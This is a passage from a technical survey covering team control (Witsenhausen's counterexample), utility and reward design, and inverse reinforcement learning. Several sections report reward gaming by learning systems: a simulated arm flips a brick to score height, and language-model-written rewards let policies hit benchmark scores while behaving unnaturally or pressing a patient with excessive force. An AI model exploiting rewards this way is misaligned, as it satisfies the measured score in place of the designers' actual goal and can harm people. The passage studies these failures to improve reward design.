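and this is negative within one standard deviation of the reading. The published expression would fit a loss equal to the likelihood with its sign reversed, and the paper does at one point call the likelihood a loss.

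If the two standard deviations are equal, the test passes exactly when some estimate lies within one standard deviation of both readings. Both curves bend downwards there, and their sum has a single peak halfway between the readings. When the readings are 6 centimetres apart, the sum has two peaks, one close to each reading, and a compromise at the midpoint scores about 36% less than either peak.

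The test is looser when the standard deviations are unequal. If they are 1 and 7 centimetres, readings 9 centimetres apart pass with d² = 0.81, although no estimate lies within one standard deviation of both readings.

The test cannot prove that a sensor is faulty or that both are sound. Two sound sensors, each with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, will differ by more than 4 centimetres, and so fail, about 16% of the time. A sensor with a constant error of 4 centimetres would still pass about half the time. Hager and Durrant-Whyte point out that the assumed error acts as a threshold. If an engineer entered 3 centimetres instead of 2, the limit would rise to 6 centimetres and the sensors in the example would no longer count as disagreeing.

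A deeper difficulty is the choice of the likelihood as a utility. Hager and Durrant-Whyte justify it by arguing that a sensor should rank estimates by how likely they make its reading. The logarithm of the likelihood gives the same ranking, but it is concave, so a sum of logarithms has one peak however far apart the readings are. Sensors with that utility would never disagree. The limit of 4 centimetres therefore depends on the particular utility values, which the ranking does not determine.

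### The pursuit game

Hager and Durrant-Whyte tested their ideas in a simulated game in which a team of pursuers hunts a team of evaders across a plane with obstacles. They adapted it from the classic homicidal chauffeur problem, in which a car with a limited turning circle chases a pedestrian. The robots move at constant speed and choose only their direction. Evaders can turn instantly, while pursuers generally need time. A coordinator, which they call the team executive, can collect information and offer incentives.

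They compared three ways of deciding. In the simplest, each pursuer chased whatever it could see and avoided obstacles by itself, so the pursuers could miss chances to cooperate. In the fully central method, the executive picked an evader and the pursuers followed it regardless of the danger, and some were destroyed on the way. In the mixed method, the executive offered an incentive to chase a particular evader, but each pursuer weighed that incentive against its own incentive to avoid an obstacle. Some pursuers then left the chase to go round an obstacle while the others carried on.

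The paper gives no capture times, success rates or numbers of trials for any of the methods. It also leaves noisy sensing, the problem that motivated the work, to later experiments. The losses under central control are weak evidence about altruistic teams, because a team utility that counted a wrecked pursuer as a loss would have given the executive a reason to steer round obstacles. Hager and Durrant-Whyte concede that one could easily develop their methods without the concepts of team and information structure, but they expected the concepts to be more useful for complicated organisations.

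### Witsenhausen's counterexample

By 1986, control theorists already knew that a team of only two could be very hard to optimise. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen had published a two-member team problem that takes a few lines to state, but its exact solution is still unknown for the usual parameter values.

One can picture it as two robots and a cart on a straight track. The cart starts at a position x₀, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. One robot, the pusher, sees x₀ exactly and moves the cart by u₁, so that it stands at x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The other robot, the catcher, sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is noise with standard deviation 1. It goes to the position u₂ where it expects to find the cart. The expected cost is

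J = k²·E[u₁²] + E[(x₁ − u₂)²].

Pushing the cart and missing it both lower the team's utility, but moving the catcher does not. The usual values are σ = 5 and k = 0.2, so pushing the cart 5 units lowers utility as much as missing it by 1.

If the pusher could tell the catcher x₀, the cost would be zero, because nobody would need to push. Without a message, the pusher can leave the cart alone. The catcher then estimates the cart's position from the noisy reading, and the expected cost is 25/26, or 0.9615. If the pusher always pushes the cart to 0, the catcher knows exactly where it is, but the expected cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

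Between these extremes lie the *linear* rules, which multiply x₀ by a fixed number α. With the catcher's best response, a linear rule costs

k²σ²(1 − α)² + α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²).

Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the lowest value of this expression is exactly 0.96 for the usual parameter values. Two rules reach this minimum. One moves the cart about 4% of the way to 0, and the other moves it about 96% of the way. The minimum is only 0.16% lower than the value from leaving the cart alone.

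When motion is linear, penalties are quadratic and uncertainty is Gaussian, the best rule for a single controller that remembers its observations is linear. This problem meets those three conditions, which gave good reason to expect a linear rule to be best here too. In 1972 Ho and Chu extended the result to teams in which any member whose reading depends on a colleague's action also has the information that colleague had. The catcher doesn't have the pusher's information, so their extension does not apply.

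Witsenhausen's rule is to push the cart to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. The catcher then only has to decide which of two places the cart is in, and noise of standard deviation 1 almost never makes it choose wrongly. The cost is 0.4043, less than half that of the best linear rule. Zhu and Başar prove by hand that pushing to +4 or −4 instead lowers the cost to less than 0.3742, even if the catcher just goes to +4 or −4 according to the sign of its reading. The best rule with two places has a cost of about 0.3648.

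The pusher uses the cart to send the catcher a message. With more stopping places, the pusher can save effort by sending the cart to a nearby one, but the places must be far enough apart for the catcher to distinguish them. *A Deterministic Annealing Optimization Approach for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Control Settings* (2014) lists the improved solutions up to that year, and *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) gives a slightly lower objective value.

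| Pusher's rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the cart alone | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.9600 |
| One step on each side of 0, at +5 and −5 | 0.4043 |
| Two steps on each side | 0.190 |
| Five sloped steps on each side | 0.166923 |
| Tseng's numerical rule | 0.166897 |

In a sloped step, the stopping place still shifts slightly with the starting position. The latest improvements are tiny, but this doesn't prove that the best possible cost is close to 0.1669.

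The search is difficult because each number of steps can give a pair of rules that neither robot can improve alone, just as the bed carriers can get stuck in corridor A. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) computes such pairs and finds the lowest cost, 0.1712, with seven steps in all, about 2.6% above Tseng's figure. Tseng makes small adjustments to the rules but also tries, at each position, the values that the rule already uses at neighbouring positions. This lets a starting position near the edge of a step jump to the next step, which a small adjustment would not allow.

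Adding a robot creates more locally best solutions that may not be best overall, even among linear rules. Zhu and Başar put a second pusher between the first and the catcher, with a noisy view of the cart and the same cost of pushing as the first. They found three locally best linear solutions. In one the first pusher does nearly all the pushing, in another neither pushes much, and in the third they share it. Sharing is best at the usual parameter values, with a cost of about 0.901 against 0.958 for each of the others. It is best only when σ is between about 4.68 and 5.31. Outside that range, the best linear solution jumps to one of the other two.

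### Where linear rules stop being the best

Witsenhausen's example showed that linear rules can fail, but not for which values of σ and k they do. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved where the boundary lies. If σ is at most ½, linear rules are the best for every positive k. If σ is larger, they are the best exactly when k is at least

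k_c(σ) = (2 − q)·√(1 − q²)

where q is the one number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

For σ = 5, q is about 0.0194 and the boundary is at k ≈ 1.98. The usual value of k, 0.2, is about a tenth of that, well inside the region where linear rules aren't the best. As σ grows, the boundary rises towards 2 without reaching it, so linear rules are always the best when k is 2 or more. The penalty for pushing then outweighs any benefit from signalling. At σ = 5 and k = 2, the best pusher moves the cart less than a thousandth of the way to 0.

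If a linear rule is optimal, the pusher cannot gain by changing what it does with carts that start extremely far away. From this, the proof derives an inequality that every optimal linear rule must satisfy. Lu and Li then compare the linear rule with every other possible distribution of the cart's final position, and find that the same inequality is enough to make the linear rule optimal.

Lu and Li prove that, below the boundary, the best rule's ratio x₁/x₀ does not converge as x₀ grows, but keeps moving between two different limits. The best rule therefore cannot consist of finitely many pieces, each given by an ordinary formula with powers, roots, exponentials or logarithms. This means none of the staircases in the table can be exactly optimal, although they may come arbitrarily close to the lowest cost.

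Nonlinear rules can also improve on linear ones by too little for a numerical search to detect. Lu and Li searched at 106 pairs of values below the boundary and found an improvement over the best linear rule at only 39 of them. At σ = 1 and k = 1, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* reports a negligible difference from the best linear cost and attributes it to numerical error. The boundary for σ = 1 is at k ≈ 1.57, so a better nonlinear rule does exist at k = 1. Its advantage may come entirely from starting positions that hardly ever occur.

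### Why planning for a team is so hard

A single robot can choose the best action for each reading separately, but in a team, the value of an action after one reading depends on the partner's whole rule, which sets the partner's action for every reading. If each of two robots has ten possible readings and two actions, there are more than a million pairs of rules. Improving one robot's rule at a time may end with both robots choosing A.

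Memory makes the number of possible rules far larger. If a robot gets one of two readings before each of five actions, it can have 62 histories of readings, and so about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ rules. A lone robot can replace its history with a belief about the state of the world, but a team member also has to consider what its partners have seen and what they will do about it. A belief about the door alone does not include that information.

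The standard model is the *decentralised POMDP*, which has the same parts as the POMDP for one robot, except that each robot receives its own observations and all share one reward. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two robots. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Unlike most hardness results, this one does not depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP.

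Even an approximately optimal plan can be hard to find. Olshevsky (2019), in *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, studies a version of the cart problem in which all positions are whole numbers and the designer may specify any distributions for the start and the noise. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown that finding the best rules for this version is NP-complete. Olshevsky proves that, with n possible starting positions, it is NP-hard even to find rules whose objective value is less than n^(2−ε) times the minimum, for any ε above 0. With 100 starting positions and a small ε, that factor is close to 10,000.

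The proof turns the colouring of a graph into a problem about carts. Each point of the graph becomes a starting position. The noise is chosen so that, if two points are joined by a line, pushing both carts by the same amount could give the catcher identical readings. The penalty for missing the cart is set so high that the pusher must rule out any confusion, so it has to push the carts of joined points by different amounts, just as joined points in a colouring must have different colours. Keeping the pushes small then corresponds to finding a colouring that uses small numbers, which is hard.

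These results concern the worst distributions a designer could specify. As Olshevsky notes, they imply nothing about Witsenhausen's original problem, which uses Gaussian distributions. For that problem, Grover, Park and Sahai found strategies whose objective value stays within a constant factor of the minimum for all values of σ and k.

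## Writing the utility by hand

A utility describes somebody's preferences, but an engineer usually has to write down the numbers. Hager and Durrant-Whyte thought a loss function should ideally follow from objective criteria related to the problem, but wrote that in practice "it is often dictated by mathematical convenience". Economists can usually derive losses from money, while a robot's designer must consider a much wider set of competing criteria.

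### What squared error assumes

Squared error is a common and convenient choice because the best estimate is then the mean of the belief. But it assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad, and that an error of 10 centimetres is four times as bad as one of 5. These assumptions suited Hager and Mintz's estimates of a box's weight, but they are much less suitable for a robot aiming at a doorway.

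Suppose the delivery robot has 5 centimetres to spare on each side of the doorway, so it hits the frame only if its error is larger than that. The camera has found two edges that could belong to the frame, so the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the doorway's centre being at 0 and 0.3 to its being at 20 centimetres. Aiming at the mean, 6 centimetres, gives an expected squared error of 84, compared with 120 for aiming at 0. But a robot that aims at 6 centimetres hits the frame in either case, while one that aims at 0 gets through with probability 0.7.

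### Attributes and weights

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a more careful method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst first lists the *attributes* of an outcome, the measurable features that somebody cares about, such as minutes of delay. The analyst then asks that person about gambles to find a utility for each attribute and a way to combine the utilities.

The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

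u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

where each uᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights kᵢ add up to 1. This form is correct only under *additive independence*. The person's preferences among gambles must depend only on the chances for each attribute separately, and not on which levels occur together.

Two coin tosses can test this condition. The first gives either a prompt, intact tray or a late, spilled one. The second gives either a late, intact tray or a prompt, spilled one. Both tosses give the same chance of promptness and the same chance of a spill, so any weighted sum must rate them equally. In the delivery example, a spilled tray has utility 0 however early it spills, so the first toss is worth 0.5 and the second 0.4. No weighted sum of promptness and intactness can express this difference, which arises because delay matters only if there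 is still a meal to deliver.

A weaker condition is *utility independence*, under which a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute are the same at every fixed level of the other. If it holds in both directions, two attributes combine as

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Each weight is the utility of an outcome with one attribute at its best and the other at its worst. Suppose trays always arrive intact and the attributes are delay (0 or 5 minutes) and noise in the ward. The analyst asks the manager to compare a prompt, noisy delivery with a gamble between the best outcome (prompt and quiet) and the worst (late and noisy). If the manager finds the two equally good when the chance of the best outcome is 0.5, the weight on delay is 0.5. If the same question about a late, quiet delivery gives a weight of 0.3 on noise, the weights add up to 0.8, and the product term gets the remaining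 0.2. If the weights added up to 1, a weighted sum would be enough.

The weights also depend on the range of each attribute. If the longest delay were an hour instead of 5 minutes, the weight on delay would have to rise, even if the manager's preferences stayed the same. Asking the manager whether punctuality matters more than quiet can't produce a weight, because the question doesn't specify how much each one varies.

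### Checking the implied trade-offs

A designer can also work backwards from a finished utility to the trade-offs it implies. If a prompt delivery has utility 1, a detour 0.8 and a spill 0, then a detour loses 0.2 and a spill loses 1, so one spilled tray is as bad as five detours. A manager can judge that claim much more easily than the number 0.8.

If a late tray costs 2 euros of a nurse's time, these utilities imply that a spill costs 10 euros. Suppose that replacing the meal and cleaning the corridor costs 30 euros instead. One spill is as bad as 15 detours, so the detour should have utility 1 − 1/15 = 0.933. The robot should take the detour even after an "open" reading, because that reading raises its belief that the door is open to only 0.913, which is below 0.933. The robot's choice changes when a spill is as bad as 11.5 detours, so the designer only needs to know whether the manager's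 figure is above or below that.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied checks of this kind to rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculations. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards scored the car that crashed higher. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* illustrates this with a car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing. Its total is 3, while the parked car's is 0.

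Some of the published rewards that Knox lists imply strange trade-offs. One from 2019 subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle, so twenty overtakings offset a collision, as do ten time steps at 80 kilometres an hour. Another, from 2020, subtracts 50 for either a collision or running out of time.

The second check uses a gamble. Let G be the total reward of a drive, and let p be the chance of success at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

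G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two rewards that passed the first check gives 1 for crossing a junction and subtracts 10 for a collision. If we ignore its small penalty for each time step, p is 10/11. This reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once for every ten successful crossings.

Knox and colleagues converted these figures into kilometres per collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that estimate would be acceptable even under the strictest reward. One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads.

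Designers may set low crash penalties because a car that still drives badly could learn never to move if the penalty were heavy. Knox and colleagues argue that designers can avoid this by starting from a better policy, or by beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The risk is therefore no reason to keep the penalty low once the car can drive.

Attributes can be as hard to define as weights. If progress is measured by the fraction of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. They suggest expressing all attributes in money, so that they can be added without separate weights. This is possible even for the risk of death, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in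 2020. Passenger comfort and obeying the law are harder to price. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concluded that research on self-driving cars still put too little emphasis on designing the reward.

### Rewards along the way

Many of these driving reward functions also reward behaviour that is only a means to a good drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Designers add such rewards because a learning robot finds its policy by trying actions and observing the reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a robot that never finishes by chance gets no reward to learn from.

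Popov and colleagues ran into this problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), where they trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the task. When they added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, the arm learned to grasp but not to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and then as that brick approached the second.

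Adding rewards to help a robot learn is called *reward shaping*, and small mistakes can spoil the result. With one of Popov and colleagues' rewards, the arm kept holding the brick, because stacking it would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking arrived. With another, the arm flipped the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that this reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rose when the brick was upside down. A fuller description would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

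Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping rewards. They started it at random points along successful runs by an already trained controller, so it sometimes began close to the goal and could learn from the reward for a finished stack alone. The goal had been easy to write down, and the errors came from the rewards meant to help the arm reach it.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

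Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns extra reward, and moving back takes it away again. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions come to

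γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot does. Every policy's value from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 for each move and gains 100 at its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward then gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1, and the bicycle can gain more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Suppose instead that each place has a potential 3 higher than the place before it, and the designer adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A move forward still gains 2, but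 a move back loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without shaping.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the delivery robot's potential is 0 in the kitchen, 1 at the door and 3 at the destination, with no discounting, and a spill ends the run at the door. The total is 4 for a prompt delivery, 3.8 for a late one and 1 for a spill. The robot should try the doorway only if it believes the door is open with probability above 2.8/3, or about 0.933, so it takes the detour after every reading. If the designer sets the potential to 0 after every delivery and every spill, the threshold returns to 0.8.

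Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other change will preserve the best policy, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several common algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the robot's initial estimates of future reward. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow learning but doesn't change the goal.

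Designers of driving rewards seem to have made little use of this result. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. They examined eight of these closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that the shaping was safe. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

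### Trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train a robot with it, watch what the robot does, and adjust the reward until they are satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. It then studied the consequences in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise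 expresses the aim exactly.

Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 rewards with one learning algorithm under different settings. They ranked the rewards by how well the trained agents met the aim, and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Comparing four algorithms on 107 rewards gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward led to a score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. A reward that works well in one test may therefore do so because of the algorithm used, and a designer who keeps adjusting the reward may only be fitting it to that algorithm.

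They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 30, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but many failed when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy arrangements. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did clearly better than their final choice. This definition of overfitting is fairly broad, because a better result with one algorithm is enough.

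The rewards were invalid mainly because people rated single states, while the algorithm added the ratings up. Most participants (83%) reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned the sum. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink for ever, although the numbers look sensible as ratings of the four states. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at nearly every step, or up to 60 in all. To eat, it must cross the grid, and it then loses 1 per step whenever it walks back hungry and thirsty.

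The participants knew the aim, and every available algorithm could learn from the reward that expressed it exactly, but 97% of participants still added shaping. The study is therefore better evidence that people shape rewards badly than that they can't say what they want. It also covers only one small task. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write the reward twice, once to define the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. They also see their results as support for methods that treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it.

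### Rewards written by language models

A language model can carry out this trial and error much faster than a person. In 2023 the Eureka system gave a model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model wrote several rewards as short programs, and Eureka trained a policy with each. The model then read a summary of the training and revised the best reward. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), these rewards outperformed experts' rewards on 83% of tasks across 29 environments, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a successor, DrEureka, that also chose how to vary the simulator's physics. Real robots could walk using the resulting policies without further training.

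*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states that rewards written by language models "typically far surpass human-written ones". Its experiments show that the results depend heavily on testing the candidate rewards. In one round of Eureka, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Of 30 refinements to systems like Eureka, only four clearly helped.

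Eureka chooses among rewards using a success score that someone has to write first. Other systems replace the score with a vision-language model that judges images of the robot's behaviour. The best system of this kind in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ranked above all but one of the earlier methods that used the score.

A high score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, however. Two of the researchers rated videos of simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies reached more than 75% of the score on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In a simulation of personal care, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly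 the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters are very few, but that force alone is enough reason to reject the scratching policy. These failures came from the benchmark's own rewards, on which the language models had done well.

Language models can also write rewards for real robots. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the reward had to be. A coding agent then wrote a program that detects from camera images whether a zip tie is fastened. People still decided what counted as fastened through the examples they labelled.

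Instructions in words usually leave such decisions open. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives as examples how far a drawer must open and what counts as finishing safely. A language model told only to deliver the tray would have to guess whether a spill is as bad as five detours or fifteen.

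## Learning the utility from people and from video

A robot could watch people carry trays and work out what they seem to care about, instead of asking the manager how bad a spill is. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether the best way of controlling a system reveals the loss it minimises.

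Suppose a porter carries trays to the usual door, with the same sensor and the same beliefs as the robot. The porter goes through whenever the sensor reads "open" and takes the detour whenever it reads "shut". If the porter maximises expected utility, and a prompt tray is worth 1 and a spilled one 0, going through on "open" implies that the detour is worth less than 0.913, and taking the detour on "shut" implies that it is worth more than 0.226. Any value in between fits the behaviour, and watching another thousand visits wouldn't narrow this range, because the porter would respond to each reading in the same way. Without the fixed 1 and 0, we could infer even less, because a porter who valued all three outcomes equally could also act this way and still maximise expected utility.

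Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in machine learning in 2000. They worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal when there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state. Many rewards usually fit, so their method picks the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In the door example, one such rule would maximize the smaller of the porter's two margins, which puts the detour at 0.57.

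That guess does no harm at the original door, but it can fail elsewhere. In a building where the door is open on 95% of visits, the belief that it is open is still 0.704 after a "shut" reading. A robot that values the detour at 0.57 would try the doorway, while a porter who values it at 0.8 would not. Watching the porter there would raise the lower limit on his value for the detour to 0.704. In a building where the door is open half the time, the same porter goes through after an "open" reading, when the belief is 0.818. Observations from all three buildings narrow the range to between 0.704 and 0.818.

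### What mistakes reveal

A person who always picks the better option behaves the same way whether it is slightly better or much better. Many methods therefore assume that people make random mistakes, and that worse mistakes are rarer. The usual formula makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the expected utility of the action and everything that follows it. A larger β means that the person picks the better option more reliably.

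With β = 10 and a detour worth 0.8, the porter would go through on 76% of "open" readings. An observer who knows β can calculate the 0.8 from the 76%, but couldn't do so if the porter never made mistakes.

This works for a single choice. In a longer task, Q combines the reward for the present step with the value of the states it leads to, and behaviour does not show how much comes from each. Cao and colleagues prove exactly what remains open. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of each action. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

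r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

makes the observed behaviour optimal for someone who chooses with this kind of noise, and no other rewards do. The office robot with 400 states and seven actions has 2,800 rewards to determine. Its behaviour supplies 2,400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and this leaves 400 free.

The terms with v have the same form as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, so an observer of the policy cannot detect them.

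Observing behaviour in a second setting can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant, if the agents have different discount factors or their actions have sufficiently different effects. If the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their theorems also assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error from a limited number of observations, but only for one reward chosen from those that fit the behaviour.

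### When the ambiguity matters

A robot may not need the exact reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a source of data is sufficient for a given use of the reward, such as computing the best policy. The test closely resembles the comparison of sensors by their partitions. The data source puts two rewards in the same group if both would produce the same data, and the use puts them in the same group if both would lead to the same result. The data are sufficient for that use if every group formed by the data source lies inside a group formed by the use.

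By this test, most sources of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from, but the result can be wrong if the environment changes. Suppose people deliver trays without a door sensor in the building where the door is open on 70% of visits. Let x be the reward for a prompt delivery and y the reward for a spill. Behaviour there depends on x and y only through the average reward for trying the doorway, 0.7x + 0.3y. The true rewards, x = 1 and y = 0, give an average of 0.7. So do x = 0.4 and y = 1.4, which make a spill better than a prompt delivery. If a detour is worth 0.8, it is the best choice under both pairs of rewards.

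If the robot moves to a building where the door is open half the time, the true average reward for trying the doorway falls to 0.5, but the false one rises to 0.9, so a robot that had learned the false rewards would start driving at the door. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's effects differ between the two environments, the expected reward the robot has learned for it could be anything in the new one. The proof needs rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as the reward for a spill does. This is a worst case, and a learning method that prefers simple rewards may do better, but the improvement would come from that preference rather than from the data.

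### Judging pairs of examples

People can also judge behaviour without demonstrating it. A common method shows someone two courses of events, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and asks which is better. If G(ξ) is the total discounted reward, the usual model of the answer is

P(ξ₂ preferred to ξ₁) = exp(β·G(ξ₂)) / (exp(β·G(ξ₁)) + exp(β·G(ξ₂))).

A training program then adjusts the reward until these probabilities match the answers as closely as possible.

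A judge with β = 5 and the usual utilities prefers a prompt tray to a late one in 73% of comparisons, and to a spilled one in 99.3%. The log odds are 1 and 5, so lateness is one fifth as bad as a spill and the late tray has a utility of 0.8. A judge who never made a mistake would prefer the prompt tray every time in both comparisons and would reveal only the order of the utilities.

Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the form of the noise. Suppose a different judge makes a mistake on one comparison in ten, whatever the pair. The same fitting procedure would put the late tray at 0.5, halfway between the other two, although that number has no basis in the judge's preferences. Asking the judge to compare gambles would avoid the problem, but gambles are harder to show as a pair of videos.

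### Preferences and mistakes

Each of these methods assumes that its model of how people turn preferences into actions is correct. Suppose another porter takes the detour after every reading. This porter may value a late tray at 0.95. Or the porter may value it at 0.8 but wrongly think that the door is open on only four visits in ten, so that an "open" reading raises the porter's belief that it is open to just 0.75. If the right value is 0.8 but a robot inferred 0.95, it would copy the detours and lose 0.078 in expected utility per visit.

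*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot settle such cases. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For every possible reward, some planner produces the observed policy, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward.

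The first porter, who follows the sensor, might want trays delivered promptly and choose well. The porter might instead want spills and choose as badly as possible at every door, or have no preferences and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same actions in every building, so visits to more buildings, which narrowed the range before, cannot show which is correct.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the explanation that the porter wants spills is about as simple as the explanation that the porter doesn't. The fixed rule is among the simplest explanations because it needs nothing beyond the policy.

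A realistic explanation must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In anchoring, a known bias, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a person's social security number changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversal, assuming a programming language that can express a reversal briefly. They only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the fixed rule, and they support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes contradict themselves.

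One possible reply is that apparent mistakes are often the best use of limited time and attention, so one could derive the planner from a suitable theory of limited reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that this approach would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

A better reply is that people judge one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that with a few of them built into the learning method, the rest could be learned from data. For the second porter, it might be enough to assume that porters answer honestly when asked how often the door is open.

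### A written reward as evidence

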